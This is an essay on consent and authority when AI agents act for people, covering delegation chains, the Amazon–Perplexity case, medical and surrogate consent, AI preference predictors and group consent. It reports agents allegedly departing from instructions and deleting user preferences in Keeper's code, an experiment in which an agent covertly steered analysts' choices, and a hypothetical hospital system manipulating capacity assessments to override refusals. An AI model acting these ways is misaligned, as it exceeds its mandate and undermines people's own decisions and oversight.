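Maya's assistant may hire a shopping agent, which may hire a delivery agent. In agency law, an agent generally needs the principal's permission to appoint another, and it can't pass on more authority than it has. If M₀ is the set of actions Maya allowed, and M₁ to Mₙ are the sets that each agent allowed the next, the last agent may take only the actions in

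M₀ ∩ M₁ ∩ … ∩ Mₙ,

meaning those that everyone in the chain allowed. Suppose Maya's limit is $40 an order and her assistant gives the shopping agent a limit of $30. If the shopping agent tells the next agent that it may spend $50, that agent may still spend only $30.

This rule doesn't prevent total overspending. If the assistant hires five agents and each places one $40 order, every order is within Maya's limit, but the total is $200, more than the $150 she allowed for the month. The agents would need a shared running total as well as individual limits.

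Instructions can also change as agents restate them for one another. If each agent passes on an instruction correctly 95 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the instruction is still correct after ten handovers only about 60 per cent of the time. The matchmaking company Keeper has described something like this, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026). Keeper says an employee told Claude to keep all of its members' preferences about looks unless they made predictions less accurate. It says helper agents then set aside preferences about ethnicity and skin tone, another agent deleted the skin-tone preferences from the code, and a month later a different agent applied the same rule to a new task.

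This is weak evidence, since it comes from one company and partly from a rival model's summary of the logs, and Anthropic rejects the accusation of sabotage. But the drift could happen without bad intent. Attaching the principal's original words to every handover would be a sensible precaution, so that the last agent can compare its task with what she wrote.

A mandate can also change while the agent is using it. In 30 per cent of Liu's situations, the simulated user tightened the limit partway through the negotiation. Of the agreements that agents then reached, 13 per cent met the old limit but not the new one. These agents were dealing directly with the user, but in a long chain of agents the change might never reach the one that makes the deal.

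Apparent authority makes this worse. If Maya withdraws her assistant's authority but doesn't tell the pharmacy, the pharmacy may still be able to hold her to what the assistant agrees to, so she would have to notify both the assistant and the pharmacy. Software could improve on this by requiring the assistant to fetch the current mandate immediately before each binding step, and by letting the pharmacy's system check it too. If neither can reach the current mandate, they should wait.

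### Whether the platform has agreed

Maya's authorisation covers only her side of a transaction. If her assistant logs into a shop's website, the shop may not want AI agents there, and Critch includes the firewall around a computer network among his examples of boundaries.

The main legal dispute so far is between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for a logged-in user. Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome, and sued in November 2025. In March 2026 a federal judge blocked the assistant from Amazon's site, finding strong evidence that its access broke a computer-fraud law. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned that order on 4 August. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, this was the first federal appeals ruling on whether AI agents acting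 for users can legally access online platforms. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

The judges had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers. Stockopedia reports that one judge suggested during the hearing that the user might be handing Perplexity a key to use. The court later rejected that view. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. They received screenshots from the user's browser and sent back instructions, while the browser communicated with Amazon. The court concluded that the user was probably accessing the site, and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

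The ruling was narrow and concerned a preliminary order. The court found that Amazon would probably fail to keep the assistant out by using that particular law. It didn't find that Amazon had agreed to admit the assistant, which Amazon plainly had not. The court also left Amazon free to regulate agents through its terms of service. The result might differ for an agent that runs on its developer's servers or acts without a specific instruction.

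Whether a platform should be able to refuse an agent is a separate question. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses an economic model to compare three arrangements for who should decide whether people may use an AI agent to do things they are already entitled to do in their own accounts.

| Who decides | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The platform | It can keep out unsafe agents | It can also exclude useful ones to protect its business, so people invest too little in them |
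| The user | Platforms can't hold users and developers to ransom | Agents may harm the platform or other people |
| The platform, unless the agent is certified | Safe agents get in and others can still be refused | Somebody has to set and check the standard |

Zhang and Xu favour certifying agents that have the user's explicit and revocable permission, keep records that others can audit, and collect only the data they need. A platform could then no longer turn away a certified agent merely because it was automated. Zhang and Xu chose the numbers in their simulations to illustrate the argument, not to estimate what would happen at Amazon.

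For a boundary specification, certification means the law sometimes overrides a platform's refusal. Overriding a large shop's refusal is easier to accept than overriding a person's, because a shop that has already admitted Maya loses little if software clicks for her. The argument is much weaker for the other people whose information is in her account. Maya can authorise her assistant to read her messages, but her friends wrote half of them and may never have agreed to share them with an AI company. The assistant may need permission from Maya, the platform and her friends, and none of them can give it on behalf of the others.

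### Consents that a person should not delegate

Ruth, who is deciding about surgery for her slow-growing tumour, could ask her AI assistant to deal with the hospital. The assistant could compare surgeons, ask about the six-monthly scans and book an appointment. It could also pass on her answer, provided the surgeon confirmed it with her. But it shouldn't decide for her whether to have the operation.

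The obvious objection is that Ruth is a competent adult, so if she trusts her assistant's judgment more than her own, refusing to let it decide looks like paternalism. Patients have long told doctors to do what they think best, and on Feinberg's view Ruth may give up even her own future freedom. Agency law offers only limited help in answering this objection. It treats a few acts as personal, so an agent generally can't make someone's will for them, but that doesn't explain why consenting to surgery should be one of those acts.

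The most practical reason not to delegate this decision is that doing so saves almost no time. Agents are useful because people face hundreds of small decisions a day, but Ruth may face an operation like this once in her life. Asking her takes a few minutes, and a mistake could injure her permanently. She can still follow her assistant's advice, so she loses very little by having to consent herself.

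The assistant also lacks information that only Ruth has. Both of her options are medically reasonable, so the choice depends on how she feels about living with a tumour and how much she fears the operation. The book swap suggests that a short conversation is a poor way to learn this. Years of conversation would help, but even an assistant that predicted her answer perfectly would give the surgeon only hypothetical consent. Ruth would still lack the say over her treatment that Enoch's father wanted over his salt.

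Ruth's assistant and the hospital's system might also run on the same model, from a company that sells to both. A human agent acting for both sides would normally need informed agreement from each. Two copies of one model might share a mistaken view of the operation, and they could settle the question of consent in seconds without any person considering it.

These reasons also apply to sex, taking part in risky medical research, and lasting changes to a person's brain, because in each case a mistake is grave and the person's own willingness is much of what makes the act permissible. An agent also shouldn't be able to agree to expand its own mandate or to give up its user's right to withdraw consent, since either would weaken the limits that make delegation safe. But Maya could let her assistant accept filming in her garden if she had told it which kinds of filming she minded, because the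 assistant would then be making a choice within its mandate.

An assistant can usually refuse on a person's behalf more safely than it can accept. Maya's assistant can turn down every request to film without asking her, and she loses only the discounts. Medical offers are an exception, because a user could die if an assistant declined a life-saving operation without telling them. Ruth's assistant should tell her about the offer and let her decide whether to accept or refuse. The law lets people appoint someone to make medical decisions for them if they lose capacity, but Ruth can still decide for herself.

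Requiring Ruth's own answer doesn't guarantee that the decision is really hers. The Insider's Russian-language news report *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 professional analysts worked through a statistical problem with Claude Code. They faced four choices between two reasonable methods, and a hidden coin flip determined which method the agent favoured. The analysts chose that method 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent without the agent's influence. Afterwards, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, but only 15 per cent mentioned that the arguments came from the agent.

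Anthropic had deliberately made the agent's preferences strong. Analysts who worked with AI were also faster and made fewer serious errors, and choosing a statistical method is less personal than choosing surgery. But Ruth's options are both reasonable too, and the analysts followed the agent in that kind of choice. Her assistant could explain the operation and the scans without recommending either, unless she asked what it thought. If she did ask, it would be better for her to tell the surgeon her own leaning first, though this wouldn't protect her fully, because analysts who had already stated a view changed it 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed.

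## Who may consent for children and for adults who lack capacity

Ruth can at least give the surgeon her own answer. An operation would cross the boundary of a newborn with a blocked bowel, a man in a coma or a woman with advanced dementia, but none of them can make a competent decision about it.

Critch's view gives no clear guidance here, although his formalism applies to all three patients. A newborn has a decision rule in his sense, and its output when a needle goes in is a scream. If a scream counted as a refusal, nobody would be allowed to give a baby an injection. If it doesn't count, the baby has given a surgeon no decision to follow. The man in the coma made competent decisions until last week, and there may be evidence of them, such as a signed document or a conversation with his wife. The woman with dementia also made competent decisions once, but she still pushes hands away and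 asks for things, and what she wants now may conflict with what she decided then.

It is not even clear when a person first has a boundary. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* raised this question about fetuses and babies, and thought the answer might depend partly on people's preferences.

### Two duties in the Belmont Report

The Belmont Report, which Critch cites as a model, also covers people who can't decide for themselves. It divides respect for persons into two duties (US health department, *Read the Belmont Report*). Researchers must give weight to autonomous people's considered choices, and must not obstruct those choices unless they would clearly harm others. Researchers must also protect people with diminished autonomy, if necessary by excluding them from activities that could harm them.

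A boundary specification needs both the duty to respect people's choices and the duty to protect people with diminished autonomy. A system with only the first duty would have no grounds for operating on the newborn, who has never made a considered choice, while one with only the second could treat any adult as someone in need of protection. The Belmont Report says that the amount of protection should depend on the risk of harm and the likelihood of benefit. It also says that capacity matures during life, that illness can remove all or part of it, and that others should periodically re-evaluate any judgment that a person lacks autonomy.

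The commission also wanted someone who understands the person's situation to give permission in their place, and the person to keep as much choice as they can manage. Researchers should normally respect an objection even from someone who lacks capacity, unless the study offers a treatment that the person can't get elsewhere. This rule suits research better than treatment, because research often doesn't benefit the subject, while toddlers object to nearly every injection, including those they need.

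### Permission, assent and growing competence

Paediatricians often call a parent's agreement to a child's operation "permission" instead of "consent", because the parent isn't waiving a right of their own. The child's own agreement, given after an explanation suited to their age, is called "assent". Assent doesn't have to meet the conditions for valid consent, but asking for it shouldn't be a pretence. If staff will go ahead whatever the child says, staff should tell the child so and ask about something the child can decide, such as which arm to use.

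English law lets some children consent for themselves. In the *Gillick* case of 1985, a mother challenged guidance that allowed doctors to give contraceptive advice to girls under 16 without telling their parents. The House of Lords ruled against her and held that a child under 16 can consent to a treatment if she has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what it involves. A child may therefore be competent to accept a vaccination years before she is competent to decide about major surgery.

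Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, discuss a harder case, based on a British one from 2008. Hannah is 12. Chemotherapy for leukaemia damaged her heart, and her doctors recommend a transplant, without which she will probably die within months. She understands this, refuses the transplant and wants to go home. Suppose an AI system coordinates her care and must determine whose permission counts. The answer depends on her age, even if her illness and refusal stay the same.

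| Hannah's age | Who can authorise the transplant? | What does her refusal change? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Her parents | How the staff treat her, for example by giving her more time or a sedative, but not whether they operate |
| 12 | Hannah, if she is competent to make this decision; otherwise her parents | It is a strong reason to wait, explain and negotiate, and a court may have to decide |
| 16 | Hannah, since English law presumes that she can consent | It is normally decisive, though courts have sometimes overridden refusals of life-saving treatment |

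At 12, much depends on how well she can weigh a decision that is complex, grave and irreversible. Wilkinson and colleagues would also consider what overruling her would involve. A treatment that is good for a child in theory may not be worth giving if it requires repeated restraint, and a transplant patient has to take drugs every day for life. Several people who spoke to the real Hannah thought she was mature enough to decide, and her doctors let her refuse. She later changed her mind, had the transplant, and at 18 said she was glad.

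In the last row of the table, a competent teenager's "yes" can have more legal force than her "no", whereas for most adults a refusal protects the boundary more reliably than a "yes" opens it. Courts have a reason to overrule a teenager who refuses a transplant, because she can't take that choice back. An AI system shouldn't generalise from this. A court hears evidence about one child and gives reasons for a decision that others can appeal, and a system with a general power to overrule competent teenagers would have neither restraint.

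### When others may overrule parents

When parents may have chosen wrongly for a child, many courts apply the best-interests standard and ask which option would be best for the child overall. The paediatrician Douglas Diekema argued in 2004 that the state should instead overrule parents only when their choice puts the child at significant risk of serious harm.

Let u be how well the child can expect to do under the parents' choice, u* how well she would do under the best available option, and h the level below which she would suffer serious harm. Read strictly, the best-interests standard overrules the parents when

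u < u*,

and the harm threshold overrules them when

u < h.

Suppose the best treatment scores 90 out of 100, the parents prefer one that scores 85 because it is closer to home, and h is 40. The parents would be overruled under the strict standard but not under the harm threshold. If Hannah were 4 and her parents refused the transplant, their choice might score 10, and they would be overruled under both.

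Defenders of the best-interests standard reply that nobody applies it this strictly, and that a child's interests include living in a family that makes its own decisions. They also point out that people disagree about what counts as serious harm, and that avoiding serious harm is a low standard for a doctor choosing a treatment. Much of this dispute goes away if the best-interests standard guides whoever decides and the harm threshold limits when outsiders may intervene. Wilkinson and colleagues describe something close to this as common ground. In their account, the child's interests limit the parents' role, and parents usually may not make choices that would be expected to cause serious harm.

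The harm threshold is a much safer test for an AI system. A system that can compare thousands of options will nearly always find one slightly better than the parents' choice, so the strict standard would let it overrule almost every family. Even when the parents' choice falls below the threshold, the system should only alert a doctor or a court, unless the emergency is too urgent for anyone to respond.

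### Deciding for adults

Adults are presumed to have capacity. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person needs the abilities that medical ethics requires for each decision and must also be able to remember the relevant information long enough to decide. An inability counts only if an impairment of the mind or brain causes it. An unwise choice doesn't prove incapacity. Capacity can vary during the day, so a woman with moderate dementia might be able to weigh up an operation after breakfast but not in the evening.

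Law and medical ethics offer several ways to proceed when an adult can't decide alone.

| Approach | What it relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advance directive | Instructions the person wrote while competent | Most people never write one, and it may not fit the situation |
| Substituted judgement | A surrogate's view of what the person would have chosen | Surrogates often get this wrong |
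| Best interests | A judgment of what would be best for the person overall | Others may substitute their own values |
| Supported decision-making | The person's own choice, with help to understand and express it | A helper can steer the choice, and some people can't choose even with help |

An advance directive comes closest to consent, because the person actually made the decision. But *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a review of the arguments, notes that surrogates often face dilemmas that the person's directive doesn't address. In those cases, substituted judgement relies on hypothetical consent. Best interests is the usual standard when nobody knows what the person would have wanted, and the only one available for a newborn.

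The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, challenges this arrangement. Article 12 recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to give them the support they need to exercise it. In 2014 the committee that monitors the treaty told states to stop letting others decide for disabled people and instead support them in making their own decisions. If nobody can establish what a person wants after a serious effort, the committee says the decision should follow the best interpretation of their will and preferences rather than their best interests. Many governments still allow others to decide, and it is hard to see how support could help the man in the coma make a decision.

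AI systems could provide this support well. A system can explain an operation in plain words or pictures, repeat the explanation as often as needed, and wait for the time of day when the person thinks most clearly. It could also steer the person, as Anthropic's agent steered professional analysts, and someone with dementia is probably less able than the analysts to notice. The support should therefore come from a different system than the one requesting permission.

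### An earlier directive against a present wish

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin discussed a real woman with Alzheimer's disease, Margo, whom a medical student described as one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin imagined that, while competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness. If Margo catches pneumonia, doctors must either follow her directive or treat her because she evidently enjoys her life.

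Dworkin would follow the directive. He thought that people care about the shape of their whole lives as well as about pleasant experiences, and that only the earlier Margo could judge what suited her life as a whole. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that people who write directives often can't foresee how content they will be, and that the patient may no longer hold the values that led her to write one. They disagree, in effect, about whether a competent person has authority over her later self, who has forgotten her reasons. Feinberg's view that people may give up their own future freedom supports Dworkin, but Feinberg had in mind someone who could at least remember agreeing to do so.

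For a boundary specification, it matters whether the directive authorises or refuses treatment. If it authorises an injection and Margo now fights off the nurse, following it means crossing her boundary against her resistance, and a system should need more than an old permission to do that. If the directive refuses antibiotics and Margo would happily take them, following it crosses no boundary, but she may die. The system could give the antibiotics while a surrogate or court decides, since they can stop treatment later but can't reverse a death. The decision would need a firm deadline, or a hospital could defeat any directive by postponing the decision.

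People could prevent some of these disputes by stating in the document whether later contentment should cancel a refusal of treatment, and whether later resistance should cancel a permission. A good form would include both questions.

### How well relatives predict

To test surrogates, researchers describe a situation in which the patient couldn't decide. One study, quoted in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, described a major stroke that had left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine. The patient says which treatments they would want, and the surrogate separately predicts the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) combined 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and found that surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates whom the patient had chosen were no more accurate, nor were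 those who had already discussed the patient's wishes.

Relatives also tend to overestimate what they know. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 667 Swiss people aged 50 and over with those of their partners. More than 80 per cent thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Depending on the question, between 35 and 81 per cent were right, and they averaged 1.9 correct answers out of three on medical treatment.

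### Tests of AI predictors

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports what it calls the first proof of concept for a machine-learning predictor of patient preferences. The researchers used survey answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used data that hospitals are likely to hold, and a third used richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the people's partners did.

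Two tests used language models. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 predicted choices between pairs of treatments that differed in expected survival, health limitations and price. The 50 patients were synthetic, generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people in Singapore to train a chatbot to speak for them. Each person told it what they valued, then decided whether they would want resuscitation in five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. After each decision, the chatbot gave its own recommendation, which the person could correct.

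The table compares the predictors with simple guesses. The simple guesses are rough calculations from published figures and don't come from the studies.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Simple guess |
|---|---|---|
| Best Swiss model | 70.6% | About 63%, by always guessing "yes" |
| GPT-4, synthetic patients | 70.5% | 50%, by flipping a coin |
| Sim and colleagues' chatbot | 75% (56 of 75) | 71% (53 of 75), by giving everyone the commonest answer to each scenario |

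The 63 per cent figure comes from the couples Meier and colleagues studied, who took part in the same Swiss survey, so it may not be exact for the larger sample. The comparison suggests that the predictors are as accurate as relatives or slightly more so, but that a good part of their accuracy comes from predicting what most people want.

Sim and colleagues emphasise a higher figure, 86.7 per cent, which is how often people agreed with the chatbot after reading its recommendation. It had contradicted their own choice 19 times, and in 9 of those cases they then said that its answer matched what they would want. Perhaps reading the recommendation helped them think. But the higher figure credits the chatbot with predicting answers that changed after people read its recommendation, and an unconscious patient can't be persuaded, so 75 per cent is the better guide.

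No predictor of patients' preferences is likely to come close to 100 per cent accuracy, because people change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients unpredictably changed their preferences about end-of-life care. Even a model that perfectly reproduced patients' answers from last year would make many mistakes about what they want now.

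### Accuracy and authority

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) argue for going further, with a language model trained on a patient's own writing and other personal data. They call this a personalised patient preference predictor, and haven't yet finished and tested a prototype. They cite a study outside medicine in which a model personalised with interviews predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85 per cent accuracy, close to how consistently people answered the same questions two weeks apart. They accept that nobody can fully validate predictions about patients who can't answer, but relatives' guesses have the same problem, so a predictor should be compared with a frightened relative. A predictor might also spare relatives some of the distress of deciding. Some people have no relative to ask,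 and six of the 15 people in Sim and colleagues' study couldn't name anyone they trusted to decide for them.

The main objection is that knowing what someone wants doesn't give you the authority to consent for them. A neighbour who guessed a patient's wishes perfectly still couldn't sign her consent form. Software also can't work out for a patient which preferences to live by. At a 2025 conference of the Australasian Association of Bioethics and Health Law, one speaker argued that autonomy matters partly because it lets people do this for themselves, and not only because it gets them what they prefer.

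The evidence on relatives supports this objection. If authority came from accuracy, a 68 per cent success rate would be a poor basis for letting a husband decide whether his wife lives. His authority must rest largely on something else, such as her having chosen him, their shared life, or his having to answer to the rest of the family. A predictor with a slightly higher score has none of these, so the husband has reason to consult it, but its score does not justify replacing him.

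Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, doubts that a personalised predictor would be useful even as evidence. If a patient's messages show what she wanted, people can read them directly, with more context than the model keeps. If they don't, the model will produce a plausible answer that reflects other people's views. This argument seems right when the evidence is a clear statement in one email, but it is less convincing when the evidence is hints scattered across 20 years of messages, which no relative could read in time. Even then, a system that found the relevant messages and showed them to the family would be safer than one that only gave an answer.

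A model that predicts a patient's wishes from other people's records could also treat mistrust of medicine as a wish for every possible treatment. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the US are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust.

*AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using predictions to help judge a patient's best interests. Impersonal data are less objectionable there, because nobody claims to be reporting the patient's own decision. Where there is time, it is better to make predictions while the person can still correct them. Earp and colleagues describe a suggestion that a predictor could draft an advance directive for its user to edit and approve. *From inferring preferences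 to enabling choice* (2026) also favours digital tools that help people write directives. The finished directive would be the person's actual decision. A competent adult could also appoint a predictor in advance to advise her surrogate, which would give it limited authority that comes from her.

Wilkinson and colleagues consider predicting what a child will want later in life. They distinguish the choice her adult self would make from the choice her adult self would be glad about. The second is easier to study, but the treatment may itself cause that gladness, as when a teenager builds her identity around a decision that others made for her. The evidence is also one-sided, because if Hannah had died at 13 after refusing treatment, she could never have told anyone whether she regretted it. Being allowed to refuse may even have given her room to change her mind. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude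 that such predictions might inform judgments of best interests for children who will later gain capacity, but are probably inappropriate for those who never will.

### When the AI system judges capacity

These standards apply only after someone has decided that a patient lacks capacity, and an AI system that deals with patients directly may have to make that judgment. Suppose Ruth refuses an operation, and the hospital's system, which is rewarded only if she has the operation, assesses her capacity. Her refusal stands if she has capacity, but if the system finds that she lacks it, the decision passes to a surrogate or to a judgment of her best interests, and the system may be allowed to operate despite her refusal.

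Even an unbiased test of capacity could wrongly deprive many patients of the right to refuse treatment. If 1,000 patients refuse an operation and 50 of them lack capacity, a test that is right about 90 per cent of each group will identify 45 of the 50, but it will also wrongly classify 95 of the other 950 as lacking capacity. The system could then set aside 140 refusals, of which 95, or about two-thirds, would come from competent patients.

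A system with a stake in the result could make this worse without falsifying the result. It could test Ruth late in the evening, after a long and technical explanation, just as it could time a request for her consent. It could also exploit Feinberg's sliding standard, which requires more evidence of a voluntary choice for graver decisions, by exaggerating the danger of refusing until Ruth no longer meets the standard.

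The most important safeguard is that the system gains no power by finding that someone lacks capacity. Outside emergencies, such a finding should transfer the decision to a person who already has authority, such as a parent, an appointed surrogate or a judge, and never to the system. Someone with no stake in the operation should make the finding, after offering Ruth the kind of support that the UN convention requires. The finding should cover only one decision and should expire, in line with the Belmont commission's view that others should keep re-evaluating such judgments.

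The assessor should also test the capacity of some patients who say yes, because the hospital's system has an incentive to question Ruth's refusal but not the agreement of a confused man who nods at everything.

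## Who may consent for a group

A surgeon can operate on one patient without affecting her neighbours, but many effects can't be confined to the people who want them. If a town adds fluoride to its water, everyone who drinks from the tap swallows it. If it releases modified mosquitoes, they can fly into anyone's garden.

In November 2016, people in the Florida Keys voted on whether to release male mosquitoes carrying a gene that kills most of their offspring. About 58 per cent of voters across the county were in favour, but about 65 per cent were against in Key Haven, the suburb where the trial was due to take place. Neither vote was binding, and the releases began on other islands in 2021. Male mosquitoes don't bite, so they don't cross anyone's skin, but they do cross the fence around a family's yard, which Critch counts as a boundary. Most voters in the county had agreed to this crossing,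 which most voters in Key Haven had refused.

### Does a group's agreement open its members' boundaries?

Critch assigns boundaries to families, social groups and nations, and deliberately includes living systems that don't behave much like agents. One of his examples is a country whose government is internally divided. This is a problem for his account of consent, which relies on the system's own decision process, because a divided country may not reach a decision even though it clearly has a border.

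A group's boundary is also harder to locate than a person's skin. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Davidad accepted that nations and institutions might have boundaries that matter, at least to some degree. A commenter replied that the boundaries of communities and municipalities depend on culture, law and custom, so someone has to choose among several candidates. The commenter saw this as an advantage because developers could build systems to match boundaries the law already protects. But in the Keys, the result depended on whether the county or the suburb was chosen.

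Even if we have identified the group and it has clearly agreed, we still need to ask whether its consent covers its members. A person's consent to surgery covers the cells the surgeon will destroy. If nations worked the same way, a government could consent to operations on its citizens. Thomas Cederborg, who writes about what powerful AI systems should aim at, makes a related point in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* and the discussions around it. He argues that groups and individuals are completely different kinds of thing, so an AI that does what a group wants may be terrible for the people in it, just as doing what a person wants may kill all of that person's cells.

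The more defensible view is that a group's agreement opens only the group's own boundary. A town council can let a robot into the town hall, but it can't let the robot into Maya's garden or into her body unless she has given the council that authority. Taken literally, though, this view would forbid treating the town's water if a single resident objected.

### The cost of unanimity

If each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all n people agree is 0.99ⁿ.

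| People who must agree | Chance that all of them do |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

Real refusals aren't independent, because neighbours read the same news and persuade one another. This makes complete agreement somewhat more likely than in the table. Strategic behaviour makes it less likely. If clean water is worth $1,000 to each of 1,000 residents, the last person to sign could demand half a million dollars and the others would still gain by paying.

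The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this problem in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They argued that the best voting rule minimises the total of two burdens on each member. The first is the harm members can expect when others outvote them, which falls as the rule requires more people to agree and disappears under unanimity. The second is the time and bargaining needed to reach a decision, which rises as more people must agree, steeply so near unanimity.

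A simple version, with invented formulas, shows how this works. Let k be the share of members who must agree, S the harm of being overruled and c the cost of deciding. If the total cost is

S(1 − k)² + ck²,

it is lowest when

k = S / (S + c).

When being overruled matters as much as having a wanted proposal blocked, a bare majority is best. Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about 50 per cent. If being overruled matters three times as much, the rule should require 75 per cent, and if it matters 19 times as much, 95 per cent. A town could therefore choose its park benches by majority vote and require near-unanimity for anything that permanently altered people's bodies.

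They also thought people could agree unanimously on a voting rule, even though they would never do so on each decision, because nobody knows in advance which votes they will lose. This is the best argument for treating a majority's decision as binding on the minority. But few people have ever voted on their constitution, so the agreement is usually hypothetical, and Dworkin's objection to hypothetical contracts applies.

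| Rule | What an objector can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Block the plan | One person can deprive everyone else of it |
| Majority vote | Campaign and vote | The result depends on who counts as a member |
| Representatives | Replace them at the next election | They may decide things that voters never considered |
| Tacit consent | Leave | It covers people who never agreed |

### Staying put as consent

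John Locke wanted government to rest on the consent of each individual, but he saw that most people had never given it. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argued that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory consents tacitly, even by travelling on its roads. David Hume replied in 1748 that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language can't freely choose to leave. He compared the peasant to a man carried onto a ship asleep, who can escape the captain's authority only by jumping into the sea.

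The political theorist Hanna Pitkin made a different criticism in the 1960s. As Singh summarises it, Locke's theory first makes each person's consent essential and then treats everyone who lives in the territory as consenting. People who don't consent are therefore governed in the same way as people who do, which makes the concept of consent redundant. Pitkin concluded that we should ask whether a government is morally good enough to deserve obedience, and pay as much attention to when people have a duty to resist it.

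Pitkin's argument applies to an AI system that treats continued residence, or continued use of a service, as agreement. If nothing people could do would count as refusing, their behaviour can't show that they agree. Bolinger's conditions for a sign of consent lead to the same conclusion, because they require that people be able to avoid giving the sign without undue hardship.

Pitkin's alternative is harder for a boundary specification to adopt, because it replaces a fact about what people did with a judgment about whether the authority is good. But it may be the more honest way to defend treating a town's water. The council is overruling some residents, and it has to justify this by showing that the benefit is large, the risk is small and the vote was fair. A specification could include a separate clause for such public measures, with strict limits on risk and permanence, instead of recording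 consent that some residents never gave.

### Preferences that no plan can satisfy

Some proposals for advanced AI require nearly everyone in the world to agree. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Davidad argued that any plan to end the acute danger from AI should be as close as possible to a fair Pareto improvement for all citizens. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, so anyone a plan would make worse off can block it.

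To choose a plan, he suggested the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ).

Here uᵢ is how good the plan is for person i, and dᵢ is what that person gets if there is no agreement. He proposed using a "random dictator", a lottery that picks one person to decide, for the d values.

Cederborg objected that this gives enormous power to anyone who wants to hurt others. Suppose one person in a group of 100 is a fanatic who, as dictator, would have an AI torture the rest, a loss of 10,000 units for each of them. Every other member then has an expected loss of 100 units from the lottery and would accept very unpleasant terms to avoid it. Davidad answered that the dictator could only choose among Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence. That rules out torture, because it makes the victims worse off.

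According to Cederborg, it also rules out everything else. In *A necessary Membrane formalism feature*, he describes people who believe that heretics must be punished as severely as possible and that an AI that neglects this duty is unacceptable. Suppose two of them, Gregg and Jeff, each regard the other as a heretic.

| What the AI does | Gregg | Jeff |
|---|---|---|
| Punishes Jeff | Accepts | Rejects |
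| Punishes Gregg | Rejects | Accepts |
| Punishes both | Rejects | Rejects |
| Punishes neither | Rejects | Rejects |

No row has two acceptances, and a cleverer AI can't add one. Such people may be extremely rare, but if one person in a billion thinks like this, the chance of at least two among 8 billion is about 99.7 per cent. Cederborg later argued that a single fanatic is enough if someone the fanatic condemns objects to being punished.

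Cederborg makes the same argument against Critch's idea that people might have agreed, before knowing their own positions, on boundaries to fall back on if negotiations fail. He says Gregg and Jeff would reject any such fallback unless the veil of ignorance turned them into different people.

One commenter replied that fanatics will usually accept a trade. Suppose a machine can make 20 cakes for nine heretics and one fanatic, who loses a unit of welfare for every cake a heretic receives. Giving each heretic one cake and the fanatic 11 leaves the fanatic 2 units better off and each heretic 1 unit better off. The commenter also cited survey answers in which more than 20 per cent of people said they would take a punch so that someone they disliked received two, which is an unpleasant but finite preference. Cederborg answers that some people won't trade at all on moral questions, and that one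 such person is enough to prevent a deal everyone accepts.

Davidad's wording allows another solution, because he asked for plans "as close as possible" to Pareto improvements. A plan that 8 billion people would accept and a handful would reject is very close to one. Cederborg's argument rules out giving everyone a strict veto. Davidad's reply about the random dictator seems to assume such a veto, but a designer could use a less strict rule.

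The deeper question is whether Gregg's wish to see Jeff punished should count. Cederborg observes that economists who call a policy a Pareto improvement silently ignore people who want heretics to burn. Some philosophers and economists exclude such wishes openly. John Harsanyi left malice and envy out of his version of utilitarianism, and Dworkin distinguished what people want for themselves from what they want others to have. Cederborg doubts that a list of forbidden motives would be enough. Two people with no malice might insist that an AI restore the same ancient temple in incompatible ways.

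Boundaries are a better filter than a list of motives. If consent is a waiver, Gregg's agreement is needed only to cross Gregg's own boundary. Leaving Jeff unpunished doesn't cross it, so Gregg has nothing to waive and no veto. The same goes for the temple, unless it stands on land one of the claimants owns. Critch's fallback also still partly works, because physical boundaries and existing conventions don't depend on Gregg's approval.

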